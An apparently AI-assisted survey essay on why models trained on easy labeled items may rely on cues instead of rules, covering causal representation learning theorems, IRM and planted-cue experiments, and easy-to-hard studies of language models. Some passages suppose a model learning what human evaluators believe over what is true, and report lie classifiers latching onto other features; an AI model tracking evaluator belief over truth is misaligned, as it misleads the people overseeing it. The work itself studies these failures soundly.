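*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) uses examples like this one to explain why a single unlabeled dataset can't reveal the causal variables. Suppose the rule feature C influences the cue S, with S = C + U, where U is independent noise. C and S generate the inputs, but C and U would generate the same inputs with a slightly different mixing function, because S is the sum of C and U. In that second description, the two variables have no causal link.

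Even the independent variables are ambiguous. If C and U are independent standard normal variables, then so are (C + U)/√2 and (C − U)/√2, which describe the data equally well.

A cue that always moves with the rule feature makes things worse, because labels don't help either. Suppose the raw input consists of two measurements, X₁ = C + S and X₂ = C − S, and the correct answer is "true" when C is above 0. S is length, measured relative to some average. On every easy item, S equals C. Then X₂ is always 0, and the mixture αC + (1 − α)S has the same value for every α. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

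| Mixture | Easy item, C = S = 2 | Easy item, C = S = −1 | Hard item, C = −1, S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.7C + 0.3S | 2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5C + 0.5S | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| S alone | 2 | −1 | 2 |

All four mixtures fit every easy label. The correct answer to the hard item is "false", and any α below ⅔ gives "true".

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Now suppose someone pads some easy items, so that each original and its padded version differ only in length. Raising S by 1 raises X₁ by 1 and lowers X₂ by 1. The only linear features that stay the same are multiples of X₁ + X₂, which equals 2C. The pairs are therefore enough to recover the rule feature up to scale, without labels.

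The length pairs don't recover the length. X₁ − X₂ = 2S changes when the length changes, but so does S + 3C, and these pairs give no reason to prefer one over the other. Ruling out S + 3C would require pairs in which only C changes. A model that judges correctness needs only C, so the length pairs are enough for that.

But whoever chooses to edit length has already judged that length isn't part of the rule. If they had edited the content and kept the length fixed, the unchanged feature would have been S. Counterfactual invariance relies on the same judgment, since someone has to name the cue. The edit must also leave the content unchanged, which is hard to guarantee when padding a real answer.

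Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, prove a general result for pairs in which nobody knows what changed. Each pair shows a system before and after an intervention on at most one randomly chosen variable, with all other random influences held fixed. The interventions must be perfect, meaning they set the variable independently of its usual causes. The theorem also requires real-valued variables, a smooth and invertible mixing function, and data that include interventions on every variable.

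Under these conditions, the pairs determine the variables and the causal graph, except for the order of the variables and an invertible change to each one. Brehmer and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a row of dominoes. One model may record whether each domino is standing, counting from the front, while another records whether each has fallen, counting from the back. Both contain the same information, with one domino per variable. Likewise, a recovered "length" might be minus the logarithm of the length, but it would contain no information about correctness.

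They tested a method based on this theorem on simulated images of a robot arm pressing buttons that control connected lights. On a scale where 1 means each learned feature corresponds to a single true variable, it scored 0.97. A similar method that assumed independent variables scored 0.34. In other simulations, the first method worked reliably with up to about 10 variables and got worse with more.

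The method also had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, which violates the assumption of real-valued variables. We can infer that the theorem doesn't cover a rule feature that is either true or false, though it might cover a graded score such as the strength of the evidence. Brehmer and colleagues describe the setting as far from practical.

Some tasks depend on what changed instead of what stayed the same. *Causal Triplet* (2023) considers how to infer an action from images taken before and after it. It hypothesizes that a representation of only the variables the action changed will carry over to new conditions better than one of the whole scene.

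### Interventions that nobody has identified

Pairs are hard to get because someone must observe the same item under two conditions. The results of von Kügelgen and colleagues require only unmatched datasets. For two variables, they require one dataset collected under ordinary conditions and, for each variable, one collected under a perfect intervention on it. The learner must know which dataset was collected under ordinary conditions, but not which variable each intervention changed.

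To see why this can work, let V₁ be a cause and V₂ its effect, and compare the ordinary data with the data in which V₁ changed:

1. For any input, take the ratio of its probability density in the changed data to its density in the ordinary data. The mixing function and the mechanism of V₂ are the same in both, so they cancel. The ratio depends only on V₁.
2. Suppose a candidate representation also explains the change as an intervention on its first feature, Z₁. Then the same ratio must depend only on Z₁.
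3. The theorem assumes that the ratio always rises or always falls as V₁ changes. V₁ therefore can't change while Z₁ stays fixed, so V₁ is a function of Z₁ alone.

A further argument shows that V₂ is a function of Z₂ alone. The proof must also exclude candidates that attribute the changes to the wrong variables, so it assumes that the ordinary and changed mechanisms aren't fine-tuned to each other. For more than two variables, the guarantee requires two different perfect interventions on each variable, so ten variables would take 20 datasets. The learner must also know which datasets form a pair.

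The variables can again be recovered, up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no amount of interventional data alone can remove this ambiguity. In simulations with two variables, the model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fit held-out data better than models with the wrong ones.

One assumption matters a great deal for cues. Every combination of values must have positive density in every dataset. If S equals C on every easy item, the combination C = −1 and S = 2 never occurs, so the theorem doesn't apply, however someone splits the easy items. (This application to cues is an inference.)

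### Weaker interventions

A perfect intervention on a variable completely removes the influence of its causes, as when an editor assigns each answer a random length. If the editor instead tells everyone to write a third less, the intervention is soft, because answers with more content will still be longer. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, point out that removing a causal influence completely is often infeasible, and they ask what soft interventions can identify.

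They find that the data still determine the causal graph, but a variable can remain mixed with a direct cause if that cause also directly influences everything the variable influences. They prove that this ambiguity is basically unavoidable without perfect interventions.

With only a rule feature and a cue, the effect influences nothing else, so it always remains mixed with its cause. If content influences length, a method can recover the rule feature cleanly and only the length stays mixed. But suppose a strict word limit forces writers to leave out steps that a correct proof needs. Length then influences correctness, and it is the rule feature that stays mixed with length. (The two-variable case is an inference from their definition.)

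Jin and Syrgkanis also allow each environment to change more than one variable, which seems closer to how difficulty bands differ. If both the causal relations and the mixing are linear, d sufficiently diverse environments are enough to recover d variables, up to the same ambiguity. The noise in each variable must have a different distribution, and at most one can be Gaussian. In simulations with 5, 8 and 10 variables, their algorithm recovered the exact graph about 80% of the time.

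Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, use text descriptions instead of interventions. They study how an image generator could combine familiar concepts in a new way, such as a peacock eating rice, and they arrange the variables in levels from general concepts to details. Their theorem recovers each variable up to its order within a level and an invertible change. It requires that:

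- the image preserve all the information in the variables, through a smooth and invertible map;
- the probability densities be smooth;
- the variables on a level be independent once the level above is known;
- the level above vary enough to affect each variable differently, which takes at least 2n + 1 values for n variables.

For a rule feature and a cue on the same level, that means the level above must take at least five values. The third condition also rules out direct influence between the feature and the cue. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding levels to get around it.

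### Recovering only some concepts

Text may depend on thousands of variables, most of which don't matter for a given task. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) therefore try to recover only the concepts of interest. They define a concept as a direction in an underlying representation, and an item's position along that direction is its value for the concept. This definition is based on evidence that large models, including language models, often represent concepts linearly.

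Rajendran and colleagues study datasets made by filtering instead of intervention. Each filtered dataset keeps the items from a general collection that score near a chosen value on one or more concepts, with some Gaussian error in the scoring. They prove that n + 2 datasets, including the unfiltered one, are typically enough to recover n concepts, up to order, scale and a constant shift. Five concepts would take 7 datasets even if the representation had 1,000 dimensions, whereas recovering the whole representation would usually take about 1,000 datasets.

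Four datasets could be enough to recover strength of evidence and length: one unfiltered, one filtered by evidence, one by length and one by both. The learner doesn't need to know which filter produced which dataset. In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values had an R² of 0.94 to 0.99 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect linear fit.

Filtering can't separate concepts that never vary separately, however. If evidence and length move together on every easy item, selecting long items also selects those with strong evidence. And people can't reliably filter hard items by strength of evidence if they can't judge the evidence. (Both points are inferences.)

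### What unlabeled hard items can add

Invariant prediction needs labels in every environment, but the identifiability theorems use only the inputs. Hard items could therefore serve as data even though nobody knows the answers, and they are especially useful because they are where the rule and the cue come apart. (The argument from here to the end of this subsection is an inference from the theorems.)

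In the example with two measurements, suppose C and S are independent on the hard items and neither is Gaussian. Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating independent sources, can then recover both from X₁ and X₂, up to order, scale and sign. This leaves two separate features to consider instead of infinitely many mixtures.

Causal representation learning doesn't reveal which of the two features determines the label. The hard items have no labels, and both features predict the label perfectly on the easy items. The theorems don't determine the order of the variables, so nothing marks one of them as the rule.

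Still, choosing between two features takes far less information than learning a rule from scratch. If exactly one of them determines the label, a single correctly labeled hard item on which they disagree is enough. If experts label such items correctly only 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the cue, the majority of 11 labels will match the right feature about 99% of the time. If the experts are right 60% of the time, reaching the same reliability takes about 130 items.

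This doesn't work when the cue is what a human evaluator would believe, because more labels from that evaluator would only add evidence for the wrong feature.

Real hard items may not meet the theorems' conditions either. The mixing function must be the same for easy and hard items, and most of the results allow only one variable to change between datasets. Jin and Syrgkanis allow more changes in the linear case, but they require some independent noise in every variable. An easy set in which S always equals C violates this, so their two-variable result would need at least two different groups of hard items.

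The inputs may be more informative if the cue matches every label but doesn't equal the rule feature. For instance, C and S might always have the same sign on easy items but vary independently in size. The easy inputs might then be enough to separate the two, though both would still fit the labels.

### Does pretraining supply the variation?

A language model is pretrained on a vast amount of unlabeled text before it is trained on easy items. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that this text is diverse enough to essentially satisfy their assumptions, and that a pretrained model would therefore already have learned the relevant concepts up to a linear transformation.

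This is plausible for a cue like length. The same claim may appear in a one-line post and in a textbook chapter, and false claims also come in both lengths, so length and truth vary separately. But diversity alone doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, which assumes distinct datasets with a particular kind of filtering. Pretraining text has no such clear divisions, although Rajendran and colleagues cite a proposal to treat each context as its own environment.

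In their experiment with a language model, they assumed the suggestion was correct. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared the model's activations on true and false answers to the same questions, then shifted its activations toward the true ones while it answered new questions. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 25.8% for a shift in a random direction.

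So the direction was related to truthfulness. But a direction that mixed truth with a cautious style, for example, might also have raised the score, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had separated truth from its correlates. The shift also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.61. The model is several generations old, and newer ones may separate truth from its correlates better.

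Under a 2025 theory by Kong and colleagues, pairs of text and images could also supply the variation. But they acknowledge that the recovered graph is difficult to verify directly on real data. The same is presumably true for language models, because nobody has a list of the true variables behind a body of text.

Human belief is a harder case than length. Pretraining text does contain some cases where belief and truth differ. Doctors once blamed most stomach ulcers on stress, for example, and later texts explain that bacteria cause many of them. A model could learn from such cases that what people believe and what is true are different variables.

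But this variation covers only mistakes that someone has corrected. Where today's best experts are wrong and nobody has noticed, the text records what they believe. The truth might still leave indirect traces, such as a conflict between two accepted claims, but a model would have to detect them without being told that anything was wrong. (This assessment of belief is an inference.)

Even if pretraining separates truth from belief, the labels on easy problems fit both, so the model may use whichever is easier to learn from its existing activations. The networks did this with the two-part images of Murali and colleagues.

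## Experiments with planted cues

Researchers can plant a cue themselves to find out whether a model relies on it or on the rule. They train the model on data in which the cue agrees with the label, then test it on data in which the cue and label disagree. Because they control the cue, they know what it predicts for every test item.

### Why training uses a cue it doesn't need

A model trained in the ordinary way can rely on a cue that fails to match some training labels, even when the rule feature matches all of them. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

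The geometric skew comes from the size of the weights that a classifier needs. It affects a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights that give every training item a score of at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary. On image data, these weights have to grow with the number of items, perhaps because a larger set contains more unusual items. Suppose the cue agrees with the label on 950 of 1,000 items. Sorting all 1,000 by the rule features alone takes large weights. The classifier can keep its total weight smaller by using the cue for the 950 and putting only enough weight on the rule features to sort the other 50, so it uses the cue.

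Let r be the size of the rule weights needed for the 50 exceptions, divided by the size needed for all 1,000 items. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in simple tasks of this kind with the cue coded as ±1, the cue's weight is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing a cue that agreed with the label lowers an item's score by at least 1.2. An item that scored 1 is then misclassified. If r is close to 1, the upper limit is close to zero and the classifier hardly uses the cue.

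When all the items in a class have the same rule value, classifying 50 of them takes weights as large as classifying 1,000, so there's no geometric skew. Gradient descent can still pick up the cue because of the statistical skew. At the start of training, the loss is about the same on every item, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of its feature times the label. If the rule feature always equals the label and the cue agrees with it 95% of the time, the cue's weight rises by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for every 1 that the rule's weight rises. The cue's share then shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it means roughly squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

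To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with each value of the cue, so the cue carried no information. For a second dataset, they repeated the copies in which the cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Repeating an image doesn't change the geometry of the data, yet the networks trained on the second dataset relied more on the cue.

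A feature can also reduce accuracy even when it has no visible relation to the label. In one experiment with photos of cats and dogs, most training images had a blue tint and a few had a green one, regardless of the animal. When every test image had the green tint, accuracy fell by 20% or more. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two color channels.

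### Cues that are easier to learn than the rule

In the two-part images of Murali and colleagues, networks relied on handwritten digits to predict the label but ignored airplanes and cars. They call a cue harmful if breaking its link with the label would make the label harder for that particular model to predict. They measure difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers an image must pass through before the prediction of a simple classifier based on the network's activations stops changing. The average depth was 2.2 for the digits, 3.9 for the coats and dresses, and 6.8 for the airplanes and cars.

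When the digits were the rule and airplanes and cars were the cue, the networks scored 99.5% on the digits alone. With an easier cue, based on a white patch that appeared in only one class and had a depth of 1.1, they scored about 69%. The standard deviation over four runs was 20 points, so some networks apparently relied on the patch much more than others.

Prediction depth can reveal such a cue early. In the experiments, unusually many images had low depth within two passes through the training data, while validation accuracy showed no sign of the cue. Someone still has to check what the early layers detect, because a legitimate rule can also be easy to learn.

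### Exceptions that a model can memorize

In the earlier example of 1,000 sums, the last-digit check got 50 wrong, and those 50 were enough to favor the rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model can fit such exceptions without learning the rule.

The inputs contain a rule feature, a cue, and many random values that are unique to each item. The cue agrees with the label on 90% of training items and 50% of test items, and its scale is five times larger, so the model learns it faster. Without the random values, the model first learns the cue and then has to learn the rule feature to get the remaining 10% right. With them, it can memorize each exception, which brings training error to zero and removes the pressure to learn the rule.

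Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear model with a very small penalty on large weights, provided that the random values have enough dimensions and the cue is strong enough. As the number of items grows, the model classifies all the training items correctly whether or not there are random values to memorize. On new items, it follows the cue if there are random values and the rule if there are none.

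So perfect accuracy on the training items isn't evidence that a model has learned the rule. Accuracy on new easy items would be more informative. If the cue agrees with 95% of easy labels, a model that relies on the cue and has memorized the old exceptions would still get about 5% of new easy items wrong.

Bayat and colleagues use this difference to change the training. They get each item's prediction from a model that didn't train on it, then adjust the loss so that items with wrong predictions count for more. This raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 66% to 88% on the photos of water birds and land birds, but made almost no difference on a collection of online comments (67% and 68%). The method needs exceptions to the cue, so presumably it can't help when the cue matches every label.

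In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with larger steps relied less on planted cues in a range of image datasets. They link the effect to exceptions to the cue that the network gets wrong with high confidence. In one of their synthetic tasks, the label is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The cue is whether a second, shorter string does, and it agrees with the label on 90% of training items. The difference in length fixes in advance which feature is harder to learn.

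### A strength score for each feature

If the cue matches every label, the model has no exceptions to learn from, so the labels can't determine which feature it will use. A 2026 experiment tested this case on text with 37 features, including language, emotional tone, hedging, sycophancy and whether a passage contained false claims. The researchers mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

They trained the model to sort passages into two classes that differed in two features. For example, one class contained Spanish code and the other English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features indicate different classes. In this example, the model classified the passages by language.

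The 37 features form 666 pairs, of which the researchers could build 663. They trained on each pair in both directions (so also on English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, drawing on the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features.

The researchers measured the winning margin in nats, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gave to one feature's answer over the other's. They then looked for a single strength score per feature such that the difference between two scores predicts the margin. Chess ratings work the same way. If language had a score of 12 and code a score of 5, the model should favor the language answer by 7 nats, or odds of about 1,100 to 1. (These two scores are invented.)

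A single score per feature, estimated from all the other pairs, predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes. The ranking was also consistent. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes.

The language of a passage and leetspeak (writing "l33t5p34k" for "leetspeak"), which both affect nearly every word, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies may therefore instead learn almost any other feature that accompanies lying in its training data.

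Making the false statements more blatant helped only a little. The researchers trained a model on pairs in which emotional passages were false and neutral ones were true, then tested it on a flat description of ocean tides in which every sentence was absurd, starting with clockwork engines under the Atlantic. The model put it in the "not emotional" class by 5.6 nats, or about 270 to 1. Across all features that could vary in intensity, strengthening the losing feature moved fine-tuned models by about 3.7 nats on average, which reversed 58% of the near-ties but not the decisive contests. The same change moved probes by only 0.22 nats and reversed one of 663 contests.

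The ranking was similar in four other models, including the much larger Qwen3-32B. Their probe rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 or more, and their fine-tuning rankings at 0.82 to 0.92. In a separate test on Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning gave more weight to all the safety-related features, but the improvement was large only for harmful advice.

Scoring each feature separately doesn't fully predict which one a model learns in fine-tuning, because the result also depends on how the features are paired. The model learned mood when the confident passages were happy and the hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. Training was also unstable when two features had nearly equal scores, and in about 40% of those runs the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly every passage.

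### Why probes and fine-tuned models choose differently

A little algebra explains which feature a probe follows. Suppose language shifts a passage's average activations by the vector a, and code shifts them by the vector b, with the two classes on opposite sides of the overall mean. Spanish code is then at a + b, and English prose at −(a + b). A simple linear probe points from one class mean to the other, along a + b. Spanish prose is at a − b, so the probe gives it a score of

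(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

If |a| is 3 and |b| is 2, the score is 5, and the probe classifies the passage by its language. The probe always classifies by the feature with the larger effect on the activations. Real activations don't add up this neatly, but their size predicted probe strength well.

It predicted fine-tuning strength less well, with a correlation of 0.63 for activations averaged over the passage and 0.85 for activations at the point where the model was about to answer. For example, a single odd string such as "xq7#Kp2v" barely changes the average, but a fine-tuned model can attend to it. So a cue that a probe ignores may still mislead a fine-tuned model, and vice versa.

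### Naming the intended feature

The researchers also added an instruction before each passage that described one of the two features and told the model to ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models relied more on the named feature in the large majority of conditions, including most of those in which they had favored the other one. They relied less on some of the strongest features when these were named, though those features had little room to improve. On the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even for the lying feature.

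Naming helped probes little, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The activations on the passage barely changed, so the instruction changed which feature the model used in its answer but had little effect on how strongly each feature appeared in the activations.

For easy-to-hard generalization, this suggests telling a model during fine-tuning to answer according to what is true, whatever a human evaluator would believe. That belief wasn't one of the 37 features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction would work. A model could also interpret "what is true" as "what the evaluators consider true" and still match every easy label. (This application is an inference.)

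Labeled exceptions helped both fine-tuned models and probes, and the benefit depended on the number of exceptions rather than their share of the data. The researchers also added every example of one missing combination of cue and intended feature, such as neutral lies, and labeled them by the intended feature. The model then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the cue was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature, and most failures involved lying and similar behaviors.

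An AI system did most of the work, following experimental ideas from people. The human author checked the write-ups and spot-checked the data and code, but didn't review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80% confident that the overall story is right. The author worries most about the process that generated the passages, which was only spot-checked. The finding that some features consistently beat others recurred across models and training methods, so it seems more reliable than any particular feature's rank.

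### A test of IRM on text

An imperfect cue may be more reliable in some environments than in others, and IRM can use the difference. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this on three text datasets, in which a model had to judge whether book reviews were helpful, sort news articles into four topics, or tell thriller plots from romance plots. They planted cues by all three causal routes (label, common cause and selection).

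For the label route, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text. It matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data it always indicated the wrong class. For the common-cause route, the inserted word followed a hidden variable that also influenced the label. For selection, they instead chose texts in which an existing feature, such as length or star rating, correlated with the label.

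The model was DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, with all its weights frozen. Only a linear classifier on top was trainable, so ERM and IRM had the same features to choose from. These are the average accuracies over three runs, in percent, where "familiar" means that the cue behaves as in training:

| Dataset | Route | ERM, familiar | IRM, familiar | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
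| Book reviews | Label | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Book reviews | Common cause | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Book reviews | Selection | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| News topics | Label | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| News topics | Common cause | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| News topics | Selection | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Film plots | Label | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Film plots | Common cause | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
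| Film plots | Selection | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine reversed tests, by 7 to 58 points, but worse in all nine familiar ones, by 2 to 12 points. Someone choosing between them by their scores on familiar data would therefore pick ERM every time.

The common-cause result is less secure than it appears in the table. Grunenwald and colleagues also report a larger set of runs, which they used to choose the weight of IRM's penalty. Their figures for those runs show ERM ahead in every common-cause comparison, at all four penalty weights, although they describe IRM as consistently better there too. They also chose the weight by accuracy on reversed data, a practice that Kamath and colleagues criticized in the original IRM experiments.

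### How much the environments must differ

Grunenwald and colleagues varied the gap between the environments while keeping the cue's average agreement with the label at 85% for the label and selection routes. With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM. Even a small gap helped, and larger ones generally helped more.

They take this as encouraging for real data, where differences may be subtle. But the environments were very large, with about 40,000 reviews in each for the book data. At that size, a one-point gap is about four standard errors. With 1,000 items per environment, it would be less than one. (The comparison of sample sizes is an inference.)

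They also flipped some of the training labels at random. In the label route, they did this before planting the cue, so the cue tended to match the flipped labels too and carried information that the text lacked. On news topics with the label-route cue, ERM's score on reversed data fell from 81% with no labels flipped to 31% with a quarter flipped. IRM's score rose from 73% to 81% at the penalty weight used in the main experiments.

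So on the news data with clean labels, IRM was the worse choice at that weight. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' argument that invariance adds little when the rule feature already contains everything about the label. IRM did still help with clean labels on the other two datasets. For book reviews, it scored 68% against 41% for ERM. A plausible reason is that the frozen model's features don't capture a review's helpfulness very well, which leaves the cue with something to add. Easy items have reliable labels by definition, so the results without label noise are the more relevant ones here. (Both the explanation and the comparison with easy items are inferences.)

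### Less artificial cues

Grunenwald and colleagues also used cues that had some meaning of their own. In one experiment, the model had to distinguish two professions, such as physician and nurse, from short biographies. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender that is more common in their profession, while in the test data none did. IRM raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%.

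ERM did worse when the professions were similar, averaging 28% for the five most similar pairs and 58% for the five least similar. This makes sense if the model relies on gender when the biography's content is harder to use. But the pairs also differ in other ways, and Grunenwald and colleagues caution that similarity doesn't fully explain reliance on the cue.

Another experiment inserted the names of actors into movie reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. ERM scored 87% when the name fitted the review and 57% when it didn't. IRM scored 73% and 67%, but did worse than ERM on unmodified reviews (72% against 76%). With the strongest penalty, the model partly reversed its response to the cue instead of ignoring it, and became slightly more accurate on positive reviews when they contained the misleading name.

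### Why constructed environments favor IRM

The researchers in these experiments chose environments that met IRM's requirements by varying the cue's reliability and keeping the relation between text and label stable. They also planted only one cue, whereas in Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis IRM needs more environments as the number of cue dimensions grows. A real dataset may have many cues, and splitting it by source or topic may leave each cue equally reliable in every environment, or change how well the model extracts the rule.

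IRM did less well in earlier tests on natural environments. Koh and colleagues (2021) tested it on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary training, according to Grunenwald and colleagues. Dranker and colleagues (2021) saw limited benefits for natural language inference when they treated MultiNLI's genres as environments. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

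These results suggest that the main obstacle is finding suitable environments. If researchers already know the cue well enough to build environments around it, they could often remove or balance it directly. IRM would be most useful for cues that nobody has identified, but the constructed tests provide little evidence about those. Using a frozen model also limits the results. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a flexible model can satisfy the penalty in training and still use the cue elsewhere, and Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that fully fine-tuned models may behave differently.

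### Planted patterns in post-training

Shuieh and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning language models on data with planted patterns. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses preferences, but its loss is based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses.

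The patterns appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training data. These are average accuracies for three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, in percent, with the 10% condition first:

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: good solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Math: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
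| Questions about a document: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a document: good answers come from its last 70% | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a document: the good response is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

DPO and KTO did better than SFT on math but worse on most of the document questions. SFT also had the largest drop, which occurred when nearly all the good responses in training were "no answer". On a third task, following constraints such as a maximum sentence length, two of the three patterns left accuracy near zero in most conditions, so those results are little help in understanding cues.

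The differences between methods don't reliably show how much each one relies on cues. DPO and KTO were already more than 20 points ahead of SFT on math when only 10% of the data contained the pattern, and the paper reports no comparison with clean data. Accuracy also may not show whether a model has learned a pattern, because a model that adds an unnecessary date to each answer can still be right every time.

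The restricted range of answers comes closest to an easy-to-hard problem. If easy math problems nearly always have small answers, a model might learn to guess small numbers and then fail on problems with large answers. Raising the share of restricted data from 10% to 90% lowered KTO's accuracy by 5 points and DPO's by less than 1, while SFT's rose by about 10. But the remaining 10% may have been enough for the models to learn that larger answers were possible, so a strict easy-to-hard test would leave those examples out.

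### Natural cues and item difficulty

A planted cue is usually simple, known in advance and separate from the content. The cues that Gururangan and colleagues found in crowd workers' sentences were many small habits of wording. Grunenwald and colleagues describe their own inserted words as stand-ins for more diffuse cues of this kind. Experiments with planted cues can show that a training method can pick up a cue, and under what conditions, but not how common or strong such cues are in the easy items that developers use.

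Many of the tests also reverse the cue completely. A cue on real hard items may only become less reliable, which does less damage.

The experiments here also don't vary how hard the items are, unlike some tests of easy-to-hard probes with planted features. Murali and colleagues varied how hard the cue was to learn, and Barsbey and colleagues set the complexity of both features in their strings, but neither group trained models on easy items and tested them on harder ones. The results on biographies suggest that a model relies more on a cue when the rule is harder to extract, but they compared different pairs of professions, and the model was trained on each pair separately.

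A more direct experiment would start with problems at several levels of difficulty whose answers the researchers know. They would plant a cue that matches every easy label, then give it the right value on half of the hard items and the wrong value on the other half. A second model would train on the same easy items without the cue. Suppose the second model gets 60% of the hard items right, while the first gets 80% right when the cue is correct and 40% when it's wrong. Both models average 60%, so overall accuracy would hide the first one's reliance on the cue. Repeating the test at each level would show whether this 40-point gap widens as the problems get harder. (The design is a proposal, and the percentages are invented.)

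## Language models trained on easy items and tested on hard ones

Most experiments with planted cues don't vary difficulty, and few studies of easy-to-hard generalization in language models check for cues. Two of these easy-to-hard studies reach nearly opposite conclusions.

### Easy examples for hard questions

Hase and colleagues gave a model easy questions with answers, hard questions with answers, or no training at all, and tested it on hard questions each time. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

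(Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

Each term is accuracy on the hard test questions. Suppose a model gets 40% of them right with no training, 44% after training on easy data and 45% after training on hard data. Easy data then recovers 4 of the 5 points, or 80% of the gap.

Their main model was Llama-2-70B, from 2023, so the results are dated. In most experiments they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. They also trained probes and fine-tuned the model on 160 examples. The questions came from ARC, the high school and college science and math parts of MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts), and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems).

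Six of their seven hardness measures are based on people or on the text: school grade, expert rating, the cognitive skill required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how poorly smaller language models predict the answer. These are the main results for examples in the prompt, with 95% margins of error:

| Questions | Hardness measure | Gap recovered on hard questions |
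|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Cognitive skill | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% ± 60 |

Hase and colleagues summarize this ratio as 70% to 100% and call the results statistically significant. But only the ARC figures for school grade and cognitive skill are at all precise, and the MMLU and StrategyQA results have p = 0.08 by the paper's own test. The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small. On ARC as a whole, ten examples raised accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8%, a gap of about 6 points, so a one-point change in accuracy changes the ratio by about 17 percentage points.

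Easy data can be the better choice if hard data has more labeling errors. On MMLU, easy questions with 10% of their labels wrong made better training data than hard questions with 20% wrong. But transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test items grew. When models were tested on college questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

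Hase and colleagues doubt that so few examples teach a model new skills. They suggest that the examples bring out knowledge from pretraining, possibly through an internal representation of truth that works the same way at every difficulty. If so, the model would be using the rule rather than a cue that holds only on easy problems.

### Ranking questions by the models that fail them

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how language models perform. They used item response theory, which test designers developed to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together. In the simplest version, each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty β, and

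P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

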